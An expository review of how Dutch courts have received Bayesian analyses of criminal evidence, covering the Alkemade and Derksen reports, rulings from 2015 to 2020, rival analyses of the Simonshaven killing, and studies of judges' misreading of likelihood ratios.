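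The Oosterland report shows how much judgment can go into a number that looks like a statistic. The suspect was best friends with a suspect in a related case. Alkemade supposed that about 200 men in the town could have been the suspect's best friend, and so gave this friendship a probability of 1 in 200 if both were innocent. Prakken replied that both men were outsiders with similar lifestyles, and that one had a conviction for serial arson while the other had been a suspect. Such men might well become friends without committing any crime together. If only ten men were realistic candidates, the probability would be 1 in 10 and this evidence twenty times weaker.

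Alkemade also sometimes set the probability of the evidence given guilt too high. Two of the women in the Breda case worked in a snack bar next to the restaurant, and they knew three other suspects whom an anonymous informant had named. Alkemade gave this coincidence a probability between 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,000 if all six suspects were innocent, and concluded that its likelihood ratio was 500 to 1,000. That follows only if the coincidence was certain given guilt. He compared the coincidence to a burglar's possession of the key used in the burglary, because he thought one or more of the women had lured the victim to the restaurant. But somebody who worked elsewhere could have lured her, and his own hypothesis allowed for both snack-bar workers being innocent. If the coincidence had a probability of 1 in 10 given guilt, the ratio would be 50 to 100.

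The most serious dispute was whether the Oosterland fires were connected. Alkemade calculated that the probability of such a cluster arising by chance was below 1 in a million, and concluded that coincidence was untenable. Prakken called this the prosecutor's fallacy. The calculation leaves out the probability of such a cluster arising through a serial arsonist. If that was 1 in 1,000, a connection was about a thousand times as probable as coincidence, but if it was also 1 in a million, the two were equally probable.

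Alkemade denied committing the fallacy. According to Meester and Prakken (2018), in *Reactie op Alkemades weerwoord* ("Response to Alkemade's reply"), he said he had relied on background knowledge about how often serial arsonists are active in the Netherlands. They answer that he should have stated this where he drew the conclusion, so that others could check it. They accept that his final calculation did not contain the fallacy, but suspect that rejecting coincidence so early influenced which evidence he selected and what probabilities he gave it. Alkemade's conclusion about the fires may well have been right, and his critics do not deny that the fires were connected, but that part of his argument omitted the figure on which the conclusion depended.

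Prakken also made a mistake. In the Breda case he said that one of Alkemade's probabilities did not follow from the others, and later had to admit that it did.

### Six rulings from 2015 to 2020

On 14 October 2015, The Hague Court of Appeal again found all six defendants in the Breda case guilty, mainly because new evidence had confirmed the confessions. It disregarded Alkemade's conclusions. The court saw no scientific consensus that his method was reliable in complex cases, where many findings depend on one another. Experts also disagreed about which findings to include, how to estimate their probabilities and what expertise this required. The court therefore considered the method "too uncertain for actual application in a complex criminal case".

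Oddly, the court did accept Alkemade as an expert in the case. It cited his doctorate in physics, his description of the method and the courses he had taught to judges and prosecutors. Prakken replies that people are asked to teach because others already consider them experts, so the teaching is not independent proof of expertise.

The next ruling concerned defence reports in which Ton Derksen, a philosopher of science, used Bayes' theorem to argue that the defendant was probably innocent. In a different case, Derksen had helped to expose the wrongful conviction of the nurse Lucia de Berk for murdering patients. On 23 May 2016 the Zeeland-West-Brabant District Court set his reports aside. It said that his result depended heavily on how he had selected and weighed the evidence, which the judges did differently. The court accepted that the method might help to find the truth if applied correctly,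 but held that the judge, not probability theory, must decide whether a charge is proved.

On 22 November 2016 the 's-Hertogenbosch Court of Appeal convicted the Oosterland suspect of seven fires and acquitted him of nine. It disregarded Alkemade's report, briefly citing Prakken's objections, and did not rule on Bayesian methods in general.

In another case, on 30 May 2017, the same court refused the prosecution's request to appoint Alkemade as an expert. It noted that both sides had called Bayesian analysis of complex cases controversial, and it said the method's reliability was still uncertain. But it rejected the defence's argument that the prosecution could not submit a report by him. Parties may therefore submit whole-case analyses to a Dutch court, although no court has yet relied on one.

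The 's-Hertogenbosch court gave the most detailed refusal on 5 February 2018, when it heard the appeal in Derksen's case. Derksen had calculated a 98.3% probability of innocence. The court found his selection of facts arbitrary and some of his reasoning impossible to follow. More generally, it objected that the method assumes all the evidence is independent, that its inputs may not be expressible as reliable numbers, and that the prior probabilities are subjective and cannot be tested objectively. It also questioned whether degrees of belief have to obey the rules of probability.

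On 12 November 2020 the same court distinguished between using the Bayesian method on forensic evidence and using it on an entire case, which the earlier rulings had blurred. A defence lawyer had attacked the NFI's use of the method, apparently relying on the criticism of whole-case analyses. The court replied that forensic institutes in the Netherlands and abroad agree on using it to calculate the strength of forensic evidence, and that the NFI had examined only the forensic evidence in this case.

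Some lower courts had already said much the same. In February 2016 a defence lawyer in Gelderland used the Breda ruling to challenge a DNA match, and the district court had to explain, on the experts' advice, why the comparison with the Breda case was wrong. The ruling's broad wording had given lawyers an argument against evidence that the Breda court had never considered.

The Dutch Supreme Court has not settled the question. In August 2020 and June 2021 it dismissed two appeals that criticised Bayesian methods, under a provision that lets it reject complaints without giving detailed reasons. One appeal concerned a legal psychologist's report and the other forensic findings, so neither involved a whole-case analysis.

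### Which of the courts' reasons hold

Mackor thinks the courts reached the right result for partly the wrong reasons. She mainly objects that they confused the method with its application. Bayes' theorem is valid even when analysts disagree about what to enter in it. The district court made this mistake in 2016 when it described the theorem itself as a disputed rule of probability theory.

The criticism is less persuasive against the Breda ruling. The court asked whether anyone could reliably apply the method to complex cases, and it listed the choices on which experts differed. If "method" means a complete procedure for turning a case file into a probability of guilt, the court could reasonably say that no reliable one existed. Its mistake was not making clear that it meant this.

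Mackor also rejects the claim in the 2018 ruling that Bayesian analysis assumes independent evidence. The simple formula that Alkemade and Derksen used does assume this, but Bayesian networks exist largely to represent dependence. The judges found a real fault in Derksen's report and wrongly attributed it to every Bayesian analysis.

The objection to subjective numbers is stronger, but the court overstated it. Prakken (2020), in *Rechters en Raadsheren over Bayes* ("Judges and Justices on Bayes"), says that probabilities can rest on statistics, expert knowledge or common sense, and that these differ in how objective they are. Even a prior probability can have some basis. If the suspect was at the scene and no more than ten people could have been there, 1 in 10 is a reasonable prior. Derksen had neither statistics nor expertise for most of his estimates. He therefore had to rely on common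 sense, but Dutch law reserves the use of general knowledge about the world for the judge.

Philosophers do disagree about whether degrees of belief must follow the rules of probability. But Prakken argues that if such disagreement were enough to exclude a method, courts could use no theory of proof, because none has general acceptance. The 2018 court also relied on a DNA match with a probability below 1 in a billion, and nobody can properly interpret such a figure without Bayesian reasoning. The court treated the match as the "fact" that the defendant's DNA was on the victim's neck, without considering the prior odds. This omission probably made little difference because the match probability was so small. Even if 10,000 people had been equally likely sources beforehand, the odds that the DNA was his would have been at least 100,000 to 1.

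Prakken thought the courts' best argument was that using Bayes' theorem does not make the inputs reliable. He adds that the same argument also applies to a whole-case analysis based on arguments or on competing stories. Dutch courts had not rejected expert reports of those kinds, but as far as he knew nobody had submitted one.

### The expert in the judge's seat

Mackor's own reason for rejecting whole-case analyses by experts is constitutional. Dutch law gives the selection and evaluation of evidence to the court, but an expert who analyses a whole case decides which hypotheses to compare, which evidence matters and how strong it is. To do this reliably, the expert would also have to know about every kind of evidence in the case, and no such person exists. But even an expert who knew everything would be doing the judge's job. Stevens and Meester read the May 2016 ruling the same way and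 agree with it.

A lawyer's closing speech also selects and weighs all the evidence, but everyone treats it as one side's argument. Alkemade, by contrast, reported his 99.7% to the court as an expert, although much of the figure rested on judgments he had no special qualification to make.

The objection would be less serious if every competent analyst got the same answer from the same file, because it would then matter less who did the work. Prakken therefore defines a method as reliable if different analysts using it get the same or similar results on the same problem. He and Meester, a mathematician, identify five choices on which analysts can differ. The examples in the table come from the cases already described.

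| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Formulating the hypotheses | Alkemade considered whether at least one of the Breda Six was involved, but the court had to decide about each of them |
| Selecting potentially relevant findings | The district court selected different evidence from Derksen |
| Determining which findings depend on one another | Alkemade and Derksen multiplied their ratios as if none did |
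| Estimating the probabilities | Alkemade put the Oosterland friendship at 1 in 200 given innocence |
| Deciding whether further findings could be relevant | The trial in *R v Clark* went ahead without the bacterial test results |

Prakken concluded that different analysts would probably produce very different analyses of the same case. He could only predict this, because nobody else had modelled the Breda or Oosterland evidence. Researchers later applied several methods to another Dutch case, the Simonshaven killing. A court also needs justified assumptions as well as agreement. Two analysts who both squared the cot death rate in *Clark* would have agreed exactly while relying on the same unproven assumption. Judges who weigh evidence without numbers may disagree just as much, so a fair test would compare disagreement among analysts with disagreement among judges.

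Alkemade answered the objection that he was taking over the judge's role. He admitted that he was not an expert on the evidence in Oosterland, but said his report was valuable because it showed the court which questions it had to answer. The report was like a spreadsheet in which the judges could replace his probabilities with their own. The form in the *Adams* retrial worked similarly.

This would answer part of the objection if the disagreement were only about the numbers. But a judge who changes one ratio in Alkemade's formula still accepts his hypotheses, his choice of evidence and his assumption of independence. Prakken also doubted that someone without relevant expertise could identify the right questions. He asked whether a medical specialist treating a seriously ill patient would let a climate physicist decide which tests to run.

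In 2018 Alkemade defended the formula itself, saying it was mathematically equivalent to a Bayesian network. Meester and Prakken replied that this is false because a network doesn't assume that all the evidence is independent, and suggested that he had confused his formula with the chain rule. They also thought it unrealistic to expect judges to check the assumptions in such complex reports. Alkemade asked his critics to emphasise what they and he agreed on, because he feared that public disagreement would turn judges against Bayesian methods altogether. His critics said that he would be responsible if this happened. They also quoted two NFI experts who had dissociated themselves from his approach because they considered it an oversimplification.

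*Supporting Discussions About Forensic Bayesian Networks Using Argumentation* (2019) proposes that experts record their reasons for and against each modelling decision. This would make disagreements easier to find and some easier to resolve, but experts would still make the decisions.

### Networks as a check after deliberation

Mackor proposes that judges build the Bayesian network themselves, with help from the court's forensic adviser. They would first reach a provisional view of the evidence in their usual way, then build the network in private deliberation and compare the two. If the results differed, they would look for mistakes in both. Because the judges would still select and weigh the evidence, this would largely remove the objection that an expert is taking over their role, although Mackor recognises that the adviser could have too much influence.

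She expects most of the benefit to come from building the network, not from the final number. To draw the arrows between two witnesses, judges have to ask whether the witnesses talked to each other. To include a DNA report, they have to ask whether its likelihood ratio concerns whose DNA it is or how it got there. Evidence that is very strong on the first question may be much weaker on the second. Judges could also enter a range for an uncertain estimate, such as 10 to 100, to see how much it affects the result.

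Doing this after reaching a provisional view protects the judges' independence, but judges who already expect a particular answer could adjust the probabilities until the network produces it.

*Investigating the value of qualitative Bayesian networks of complete cases* is the first exploratory study of the idea. Hampson and van Leeuwen separately modelled a 2025 appeal judgment that convicted a man of robbing a supermarket at gunpoint. The evidence included camera footage, witnesses, the robber's gait, a gun and phone location data, and no single item was very strong. Each of them first drew a network without numbers and then added probabilities.

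The first network had 23 variables and the second had 52, partly because one modeller had a free version of the software that limited the size of the network. One modeller also built from standard patterns of evidence, while the other built from the sequence of events. The smaller network took 3.1 hours and the larger one took 9.5 hours. Legal professionals told the researchers that even the 5.5 hours needed to read the case and draw the larger network without numbers might be too long for judges in deliberation.

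Neither modeller found a probabilistic fallacy in the judgment, but both found gaps in its reasoning. The court had treated the defendant's car and gun as matching the robber's without information about how common such cars and guns were. It had also assumed that several sightings were of the same man. Both modellers said that drawing the network made them think harder about how the evidence was connected, though a careful reader might have noticed these gaps without one.

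Adding numbers led both modellers to change their networks. While filling in a probability table, one realised that the network needed a variable for whether the robber's gun was gold. The other renamed, redefined or replaced 18 of the 52 variables. Both said that they noticed such problems because they had to supply probabilities, not because they had spent longer on the case. People who leave numbers out to avoid arguments about subjectivity may therefore miss mistakes in their networks.

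The study could not show whether the check would work in court. The modellers were also the study's authors, both doctoral researchers with experience of Bayesian networks, and they studied only one case. They used only the evidence mentioned in the judgment, so they could not tell whether the court had overlooked something in the file.

In *Casing the Joint* (August 2026), the same researchers, van Leeuwen and Hampson, built a joint network of the robbery and tested whether its results made sense to them. They started from a probability of guilt of 1 in 10,000, based roughly on the number of gun-owning men in the area. With all the evidence included, the network gave 99.8%, but some of the likelihood ratios behind this figure looked wrong. The gun evidence had a ratio of 1, so it made no difference, even though the witnesses had described a silver gun and the defendant's was gold. The strongest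 evidence, with a ratio of 141, came from a witness who at first recognised only the robber's accent and identified him as her former partner after learning who the defendant was. Without her identification, the probability of guilt was 78%.

The same network shows how large an error Alkemade's formula can produce. Three items about the car had separate likelihood ratios of 7, 12 and 14, which multiply to about 1,200. In the network, the three together multiplied the odds of guilt by only about 3, raising the probability from 73% to 89%. Multiplying the prior odds by the separate ratios for all the evidence, as Alkemade's formula requires, gives odds of guilt of about 15 million to 1. The network, which allows for dependence between items, gives about 500 to 1. Both calculations use the same modellers' probabilities, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption of independence.

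*Combatting Bayesian Criticism* (Hampson, 2026) offers judges a less demanding alternative, a checklist based on common errors in probabilistic reasoning. Judges using it state the competing hypotheses, consider the prior probability and ask whether items of evidence depend on one another, without drawing a network or choosing any numbers. Hampson has not yet tested it with judges. The checklist should take much less time than a network, but it omits the step that led both modellers in the robbery study to revise their work.

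## The Simonshaven killing analysed by rival methods

The Simonshaven case, a Dutch manslaughter case, partly tests Prakken's prediction that different analysts would model the same case very differently. Researchers from law, psychology, philosophy, mathematics and computing met at workshops between 2015 and 2017 and analysed the case by their own methods. *Topics in Cognitive Science* published six analyses and four commentaries in 2020. Prakken, Bex and Mackor (2020), who edited the issue, explain in *Editors' Review and Introduction* that the analysts had translations of the court rulings and the lawyers' arguments, but not the case files. The project's aim was to see how well each method examines a court's reasoning, not to identify the killer.

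### The evidence against Ed Lourens

One August evening, Ed and Jenny Lourens (the names are fictional) were in the woods near Simonshaven, a village close to Rotterdam. Somebody strangled Jenny and beat her about the head, probably with the handle of a gun. Ed said they had been walking for about an hour when a man jumped out of the bushes and attacked them. He said he passed out and woke to find his wife lying beside him. After giving this account, he refused to answer questions. A Rotterdam court convicted him of manslaughter in November 2012.

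Before Ed's appeal, it emerged that a man the analysts call Perry Sultan had attacked and killed other women in the same area. The police found a map in Perry's house with a cross near where Jenny died, and then discovered a pit there. An accomplice said Perry hid in such pits. The Hague Court of Appeal nevertheless convicted Ed again in February 2015.

*The Hybrid Theory of Stories and Arguments Applied to the Simonshaven Case* (Bex, 2020) gives the fullest account of the evidence. These are the main items.

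| Evidence | Prosecution's explanation | Defence's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jenny's blood on Ed's clothes and shoes | He beat her | He lay unconscious beside her |
| Gunshot residue on Ed's hands and Jenny's head | He hit her with his gun | He took her hand when he woke, or the residue settled on him as a bystander |
| Marriage problems and Ed's earlier threats | He had a motive | The couple were getting on better |
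| Witnesses who saw people at a car like Ed's when he was supposedly walking | He lied about the walk | The witnesses could not have seen this from where they stood |
| Forty minutes before Ed stopped a passing car, and three cigarettes smoked beside the body | He was unsure what to do, then drove off to dump the gun | He was confused, illiterate and did not know the emergency number |
| A bump on Ed's forehead | He fell on the road afterwards | The attacker knocked him out |
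| An unknown man's DNA on a cartridge | It was there before the crime | The attacker left it |
| Perry's attacks, map and pit | Nothing placed him at the scene, and he did not fit Ed's description | A man like the one Ed described really existed |

### A Bayesian network made from standard patterns

In *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks* (2018), Fenton, Neil and colleagues wanted to show that a small group can model a complex case quickly. The four of them spent about 24 hours on it in total. They built the network from reusable patterns they call idioms.

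The most common pattern separates what a source says from whether it is true. Two arrows run to the statement, one from the fact in question and one from the source's credibility. The statement has a likelihood ratio of 99 if the source is credible and 1 if not. Fenton and colleagues gave passing witnesses a 90% chance of being credible, but gave Ed's associates, who said he owned a gun, only 30%. If a source who isn't credible is equally likely to say yes or no, the overall ratio is about 16 for a passing witness's statement and below 2 for an associate's. The pattern also accounts for one kind of dependence, because Ed's statements share a single credibility variable. Evidence that he lied about the walk therefore also weakens his account of the attacker.

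A second pattern links causes to consequences. If Ed owned a gun, he may have used it to kill Jenny, and if he did, he may have thrown it away at the pumping station. A third makes opportunity and motive necessary for guilt. Fenton and colleagues added physical capability to these because the defence said Ed was too weak. Another combines the prosecution's and defence's accounts by requiring that either Ed or the man in the bushes killed Jenny, but not both.

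The prior is based on opportunity. As in *R v Adams*, the defendant starts out no more likely to be guilty than anyone else in a pool of possible culprits. Nobody disputed that Ed was at the scene, so Fenton and colleagues limited the pool to the people in the wood. Nobody knew how many people were there, so they modelled the number as an uncertain variable. This gave a prior probability of guilt of just over 1%. They then entered the evidence in stages. The last column is calculated from their percentages, which they rounded down.

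| Evidence added | Probability of guilt | Approximate effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | |
| Ed's motive and physical capability | 21% | × 20 or more |
| His ownership of this type of gun, and a car at the pumping station | 53% | × 4 |
| The forensic gun evidence | 93% | × 12 |
| A witness who saw the couple in their car, against Ed's account of a walk | 96% | × 2 |
| The police's failure to find the man, and their poor handling of the scene | 80% | ÷ 6 |
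| Perry's similar attacks, map and pit, with Ed's account of an attacker | 46% | ÷ 5 |
| The mismatch between Perry and Ed's description | 74% | × 3 |

The final 74% is well below the 95% that Fenton and colleagues take as the threshold for conviction. The largest increase between stages comes from motive and capability, which is a lot of weight for facts that are true of many innocent husbands. The increase is large because the network treats both as necessary for guilt, so doubt about them had kept the starting figure low.

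The gun evidence has the next largest effect. If the forensic evidence had no credibility, the probability of guilt would fall to about 18%. The network does not make clear what the gun evidence consists of. Fenton and colleagues call it a gun match, but the police never found a gun. According to Bex, witnesses said that Ed's gun looked similar to the one used, and the cartridges were similar to those for his gun. The strength of such a match depends on how common the gun was, and the court in *R v T* asked the same question about training shoes.

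### How many people were in the wood

To test the result, Fenton and colleagues changed each of the network's 99 independent probabilities in turn. Only seven of these changes could raise the probability of guilt to 95%, and several would require an unreasonable assumption, such as that the forensic evidence is certain to be credible. They conclude that the model is reasonably robust and that critics exaggerate the problem of subjective inputs. But changing one number at a time cannot show the combined effect of two or three modest changes.

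The result depends heavily on the size of the pool, which nobody knew. If only ten people were in the wood, the same network gives a probability of guilt just over 95%, so the size of the pool could decide the verdict. After the workshop, Fenton and colleagues developed a more systematic version of the opportunity prior, which they say would probably have given a smaller pool.

The way the analyst counts the other possible killers may also have decided the outcome of another of the six analyses, by Christian Dahlman, a legal scholar and philosopher. Instead of a network, he used the chain rule, which allows for dependence, and gave some groups of related evidence a single likelihood ratio. Grouping evidence this way is mathematically correct but shows less of how the items are connected. His analysis, like the other numerical one, left reasonable doubt about guilt. Dahlman was a co-author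 of the new method for the prior but did not use it here. Prakken and colleagues think that if he had, his probability of guilt might well have been above his threshold.

### Meester's objection to the numbers

Meester objects in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court* (2020) that nobody can justify most of the probabilities in such an analysis. Dahlman had estimated that one group of evidence was five times more likely if Ed was guilty. Meester asks, "Why 5? Why not 25? Why not 2?" If the odds were even before this evidence, a ratio of 2 gives a 67% probability of guilt, a ratio of 5 gives 83% and a ratio of 25 gives 96%. An analysis multiplies many such ratios, so the effects of these choices can accumulate.

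Dahlman's paper contains a partial answer. He says that Bayesian models represent our reasoning about the world, not the world itself, and help us avoid mistakes. He also argues that using numbers forces analysts to state assumptions that others can examine. Fenton and colleagues similarly say that judges must make these judgments anyway, and that putting numbers on them at least opens them to challenge. Meester replies that an unexplained number doesn't reveal anyone's reasoning. This is a fair criticism of a bare "5", but not of the whole analysis. Dahlman used his method to check the courts' rulings for three common errors, and reported finding all of them: assuming that two hypotheses cover every possibility, overlooking dependence, and neglecting how probable the evidence is if the defendant is innocent. Meester agrees that the method helps to avoid these errors and that the court may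 well have overestimated the evidence. In his own casework, he uses Bayesian reasoning to clarify the logic and includes numbers only where he can support them.

Meester also expects two teams working separately to produce vastly different networks, so a sensitivity test on one network cannot show that its answer is right. Dahlman had drawn an unpublished network very different from the one by Fenton and colleagues. But the members of Fenton's group first made separate drafts, which they describe as reasonably consistent in variables and causal structure. However, they all used the same patterns, so their agreement suggests that the patterns make modelling more repeatable, not that they make it more accurate.

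Meester's most technical objection concerns the rule that either Ed or the man in the bushes was the killer. The network has a separate variable for each man, and a third that excludes the combinations in which both or neither did it. This distorts the probabilities. Suppose an analyst wants to give Ed a 10% chance and the other man 90%, and enters these as independent probabilities. The chance that only Ed did it is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the chance that only the other man did it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Once the network excludes the other combinations, Ed's chance is 0.01 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.2%, instead of 10%. Fenton and colleagues told Meester privately that they had used this incorrect shortcut but thought the error was not very significant. He could not check this. A network can therefore seem to represent a dispute accurately and still contain a mistake that only a specialist would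 notice.

### Arguments, scenarios and stories

The other methods do not require a probability for each item of evidence. In *A Scenario Approach to the Simonshaven Case*, van Koppen and Mackor (2020) compare complete accounts of what happened by how well each one fits together, agrees with what we know about the world, and explains the established facts. Evidence is most useful when one account explains it and the rival doesn't. The trial court relied on the blood on Ed's shoes, but he was next to Jenny on either account, so the blood hardly distinguishes between the two accounts. In probabilistic terms, its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Bex reaches the same conclusion about both the blood and the gunshot residue.

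Van Koppen and Mackor also distinguish between an account that predicts a fact and one that its supporters adjust afterwards. The prosecution had to adjust its account when an unknown man's DNA turned up on a cartridge. Ed described an attacker in the bushes as soon as the police arrived, and the prosecutor said at the trial that Ed might as well have blamed Martians. The later discovery of a man who attacked people in just this way therefore supports Ed's account, because an invented story would have been unlikely to come true. But Ed's description was too vague for a precise test, and the details he did give did not fit Perry.

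Officers guarding the scene heard noises in the bushes and did not investigate. Van Koppen and Mackor think that Ed should not suffer for this failure, but they say they have found no way to include it in their scenario analysis. The Bayesian network includes it by assuming a 50% probability that the police would miss a man in the bushes if they handled the scene badly. If that probability were about 8%, the failure to find anyone there would raise the probability of guilt to 95%. The network requires the analyst to estimate this probability, which the scenario method does not, but there was little basis for the estimate.

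*An Argumentation-Based Analysis of the Simonshaven Case* (Prakken, 2020) uses something like a Wigmore chart with added rules for settling conflicts. Each argument goes from evidence to a conclusion through a generalisation, such as "what witnesses say is usually true". An opponent can deny a premise, argue for the opposite conclusion or point to an exception. For example, the police found no gun at the scene, which suggests that the killer did not use one. The prosecution replied that Ed had time to get rid of a gun, which blocks the inference without proving that he had one.

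Prakken then accepts an argument if every argument that defeats it is rejected, and rejects it if an accepted argument defeats it. When two arguments defeat each other, there is more than one way to satisfy these rules. The argument for Ed's guilt depends on there being no other plausible attacker. If we accept the argument that Perry was not a plausible attacker, the argument for guilt survives, but if we accept the opposite argument, it fails. Both positions are consistent, so Prakken classes guilt as "defensible", which is not enough for a conviction. To go further, the court would have to decide how strong the evidence pointing to Perry is, whether the police searched properly for traces of another attacker, and whether Ed's behaviour afterwards makes sense if Perry did it.

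This gives a judge a short list of issues to resolve, which a figure of 74% does not. However, a minor dispute can have too much influence, because each argument either defeats another or doesn't. Prakken's remedy is to restate an argument without the lost premise and treat the new version as somewhat weaker. He accepts that the method has no systematic way to determine how much weaker it is.

Bex combines the two approaches. He sets out three stories, in which the killer is Ed, an unknown man or Perry, and attaches more than 50 arguments for and against their details. He also compares each story with familiar types of event to find gaps. For example, if the attacker was a robber, we would expect him to steal something, but nobody took the couple's valuables. If he was a madman, it is odd that he hardly hurt Ed. Bex finds that the story of Ed's guilt has the most support, the fewest contradictions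 and the fewest gaps. He points out that such rankings are crude because they ignore how strong each item is.

He also has a good criticism of Bayesian networks. His analysis includes "mad killers are not common" as a statement that anyone can dispute, but a network might include it only as a low prior probability. If a critic changed that number, there would be no record that people had disagreed, or why.

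### How much doubt is reasonable

All the analysts who worked without numbers had to explain when a weaker account is still good enough to prevent a conviction. Di Bello (2019), in *Plausibility and Reasonable Doubt in the Simonshaven Case*, argues that neither Prakken nor van Koppen and Mackor explained this. The defence only had to show that Ed's story was plausible enough to leave a reasonable doubt, not that it was true or even probable. The prosecution's scenario was clearly better, and Di Bello thinks that even the defence would have agreed. A method for choosing the better scenario therefore doesn't determine whether the weaker one leaves a reasonable doubt.

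Prakken would convict only if the argument for guilt survives under every consistent way of accepting and rejecting the arguments. Di Bello thinks the test may be too strict, because it is hard to imagine evidence that would meet it. The court could consider only the plausible ways of resolving the conflicts, but then it would need to know what "plausible" means, which is what the test was supposed to explain.

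Prakken had already called the lack of a systematic account of uncertainty a weak point of his approach. Van Koppen and Mackor also accept that their criteria need more work, but they want a method that lawyers can use themselves, and they doubt that a formal calculation would improve decisions. Numbers solve only part of Di Bello's problem. Fenton and colleagues can say that 74% falls short of 95%, but they chose that threshold themselves rather than taking it from the law.

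Verheij (2019), in *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case With and Without Probabilities*, shows how a court can get from "most likely" to "proved". He ranks four possibilities, which are Ed's guilt, Perry, another robber, and something else. The ranking needs no numbers, but for illustration he gives them probabilities of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%. If the evidence excludes Perry, the rest must add up to 100%, so the other robber rises from 20% to 25%, and Ed's guilt rises from 50% to only 62.5%. To reach proof beyond reasonable doubt, the court also has to exclude the other robber and something else.

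Verheij's analysis ends with guilt proved because he was reconstructing the appeal court's reasoning and removed each possibility where the court did, so it does not independently support the conviction. It does show where the court's reasoning may be weak. The court excluded an unknown robber after further investigation failed to connect one to the crime, but that failure is weak evidence that there was no robber, and an unknown man's DNA was found on a cartridge.

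The methods also treat Ed's silence differently. Prakken gives it no weight, although Dutch law allows judges to draw conclusions from it. In Verheij's reconstruction, it is the last item that rules out another explanation. Bex thinks that once the case against Ed was strong and the alternatives were weak, Ed had a rational burden to answer questions about his story. A reader who disagrees with these outcomes may therefore be disagreeing about the right to silence rather than the evidence.

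### A separate network for each side

Neil, Fenton and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging*, propose a way to avoid forcing both sides into one network. The prosecution and the defence each have their own, with their own variables, arrows and probabilities. The judge or juror first gives each network a weight, which is the probability that its whole account is right. This is different from the prior probability of guilt. The weights then change according to how well each network accounts for all the facts, including those that its side would prefer to ignore:

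new weight ∝ old weight × probability of the facts according to that network

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the new weights must add up to 1. The overall probability of guilt is the average of the two networks' answers, using these weights.

The example is an invented murder, not Simonshaven. The prosecution has a DNA match, an eyewitness and testimony that the defendant had made threats. The defence says the defendant was a friend of the victim, and his partner says he was at the cinema with her. The prosecution's network starts with a weight of 0.8 and the defence's with 0.2. The prosecution's network gives the facts a probability of 0.33 if the defendant is guilty, and the defence's gives them 0.05 if he is innocent. The defence's figure is low because its network ignores four of the six facts. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.8 × 0.33 = 0.264 and 0.2 ×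 0.05 = 0.01, so the prosecution's new weight is 0.264 ÷ 0.274, or about 96%. Guilt is almost certain in the prosecution's network and innocence is almost certain in the defence's, so the weighted average probability of guilt is also about 96%.

It then emerges that the defendant often visited the place where the police found his DNA, that the eyewitness had failed to pick him out at an identity parade, and that the witness to the threats belonged to a rival gang. Security video that the police had withheld also appears to show him at the cinema. The probability of the facts falls to 0.00001 in the prosecution's network and rises to 0.091 in the defence's. Nearly all the weight moves to the defence, and the probability of guilt falls to 0.03% according to Neil and colleagues, though their own inputs give about 0.07%. Much of this change comes from the judgment that the video had a probability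 of only 0.001 if the prosecution was right. If that probability were 0.1, the probability of guilt would be about 4%.

Keeping the networks separate removes the need for the faulty rule that joined the two killers in the Simonshaven network. Neither side has to adopt the other's view of what causes what, and a reader can see which facts each side has failed to explain. But the method doesn't resolve Meester's objection, because it keeps all the unsupported probabilities and also requires the two starting weights. Neil and colleagues say they can offer little guidance on choosing those weights. The method also penalises a defence that leaves facts unexplained, although the law does not require the defence to explain them. The judge can reduce the penalty by modelling the reasons for the defence's silence.

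The method also assumes that exactly one of the two networks is right, so it could miss a third explanation, such as the infection in *R v Clark*. Neil and colleagues suggest adding a default model, based on the Scottish verdict of "not proven", for cases where neither side's account is convincing. The judge would then have to decide how much weight to give that model.

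## How well judges and lay readers understand probabilistic evidence

In *R v Adams* the Court of Appeal predicted that Bayesian evidence would confuse judges and jurors. Researchers have since tested parts of that prediction, mostly in the Netherlands, where judges regularly receive likelihood ratios from forensic experts. In the most detailed experiment, most of the judges and most of the forensic experts committed the prosecutor's fallacy.

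### The same reports read by judges, lawyers and experts

De Keijser, Elffers and colleagues (2009) report that experiment in *Bijkans begrepen?* ("Nearly understood?"). In autumn 2008 they posted two invented forensic reports to criminal judges, defence lawyers, and experts, some of them trainees, at the Dutch forensic institute (NFI). One report compared tape from a petrol station robbery with a roll from the suspect's home. Its findings were "slightly more likely" if the tape came from that roll. The other compared camera images of a street robber with a photograph of the suspect. Its findings were "much more likely" if they showed the same person.

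After each report, participants decided whether each of seven statements was a correct interpretation of the expert's conclusion. Random guessing would give 3.5 correct answers on average. Participants also rated their own understanding from 1 to 7.

| | Judges | Defence lawyers | NFI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 118 | 69 | 99 |
| Response rate | 45% | 19% | 68% |
| Average number right, out of 7 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
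| Six or seven right, tape report | 18% | 10% | 48% |
| Six or seven right, face report | 9% | 6% | 42% |
| Average self-rating, out of 7 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 6.2 |

The statement that misled most people was that the suspect was much more likely than somebody else to be the person in the images. More than 80% of the judges and lawyers accepted it, as did 63% of the experts. Results were similar for the matching statement about the tape. Accepting either statement is a form of the prosecutor's fallacy, because the report compared the probabilities of the findings, not of the hypotheses.

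Defence lawyers also made a mistake that favours their clients, known as the defence fallacy. In the tape case, 52% of them accepted the argument that, because other rolls would also match, the tape very probably did not come from the suspect's roll. This argument leaves out how many other rolls the match has excluded.

The misleading statements did not create these errors. Before seeing them, the participants had put the conclusions into their own words, and many had already committed the prosecutor's fallacy, with one writing only "It's him."

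People also interpreted the verbal scale differently. De Keijser and colleagues asked some participants which numbers they associated with its five phrases. Nearly half wanted no numbers at all. Experts often chose 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, while judges and lawyers relatively often chose 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. "Much more likely" is the fourth phrase, so an expert could use it to mean 1,000 and a reader could take it to mean 4. This mistake makes readers underestimate the evidence, whereas the prosecutor's fallacy usually makes them overestimate it.

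The experiment has several limits. The judges could not ask a colleague or question the expert, as they could in a real case. So few lawyers replied that they may not represent their profession. Some of the "correct" statements are debatable, such as the one that called the findings of the face comparison "very incriminating". A careful reader might have lost marks by rejecting them, but this does not affect the results for the prosecutor's fallacy. The researchers also did not test whether misreading a report leads judges to a wrong verdict.

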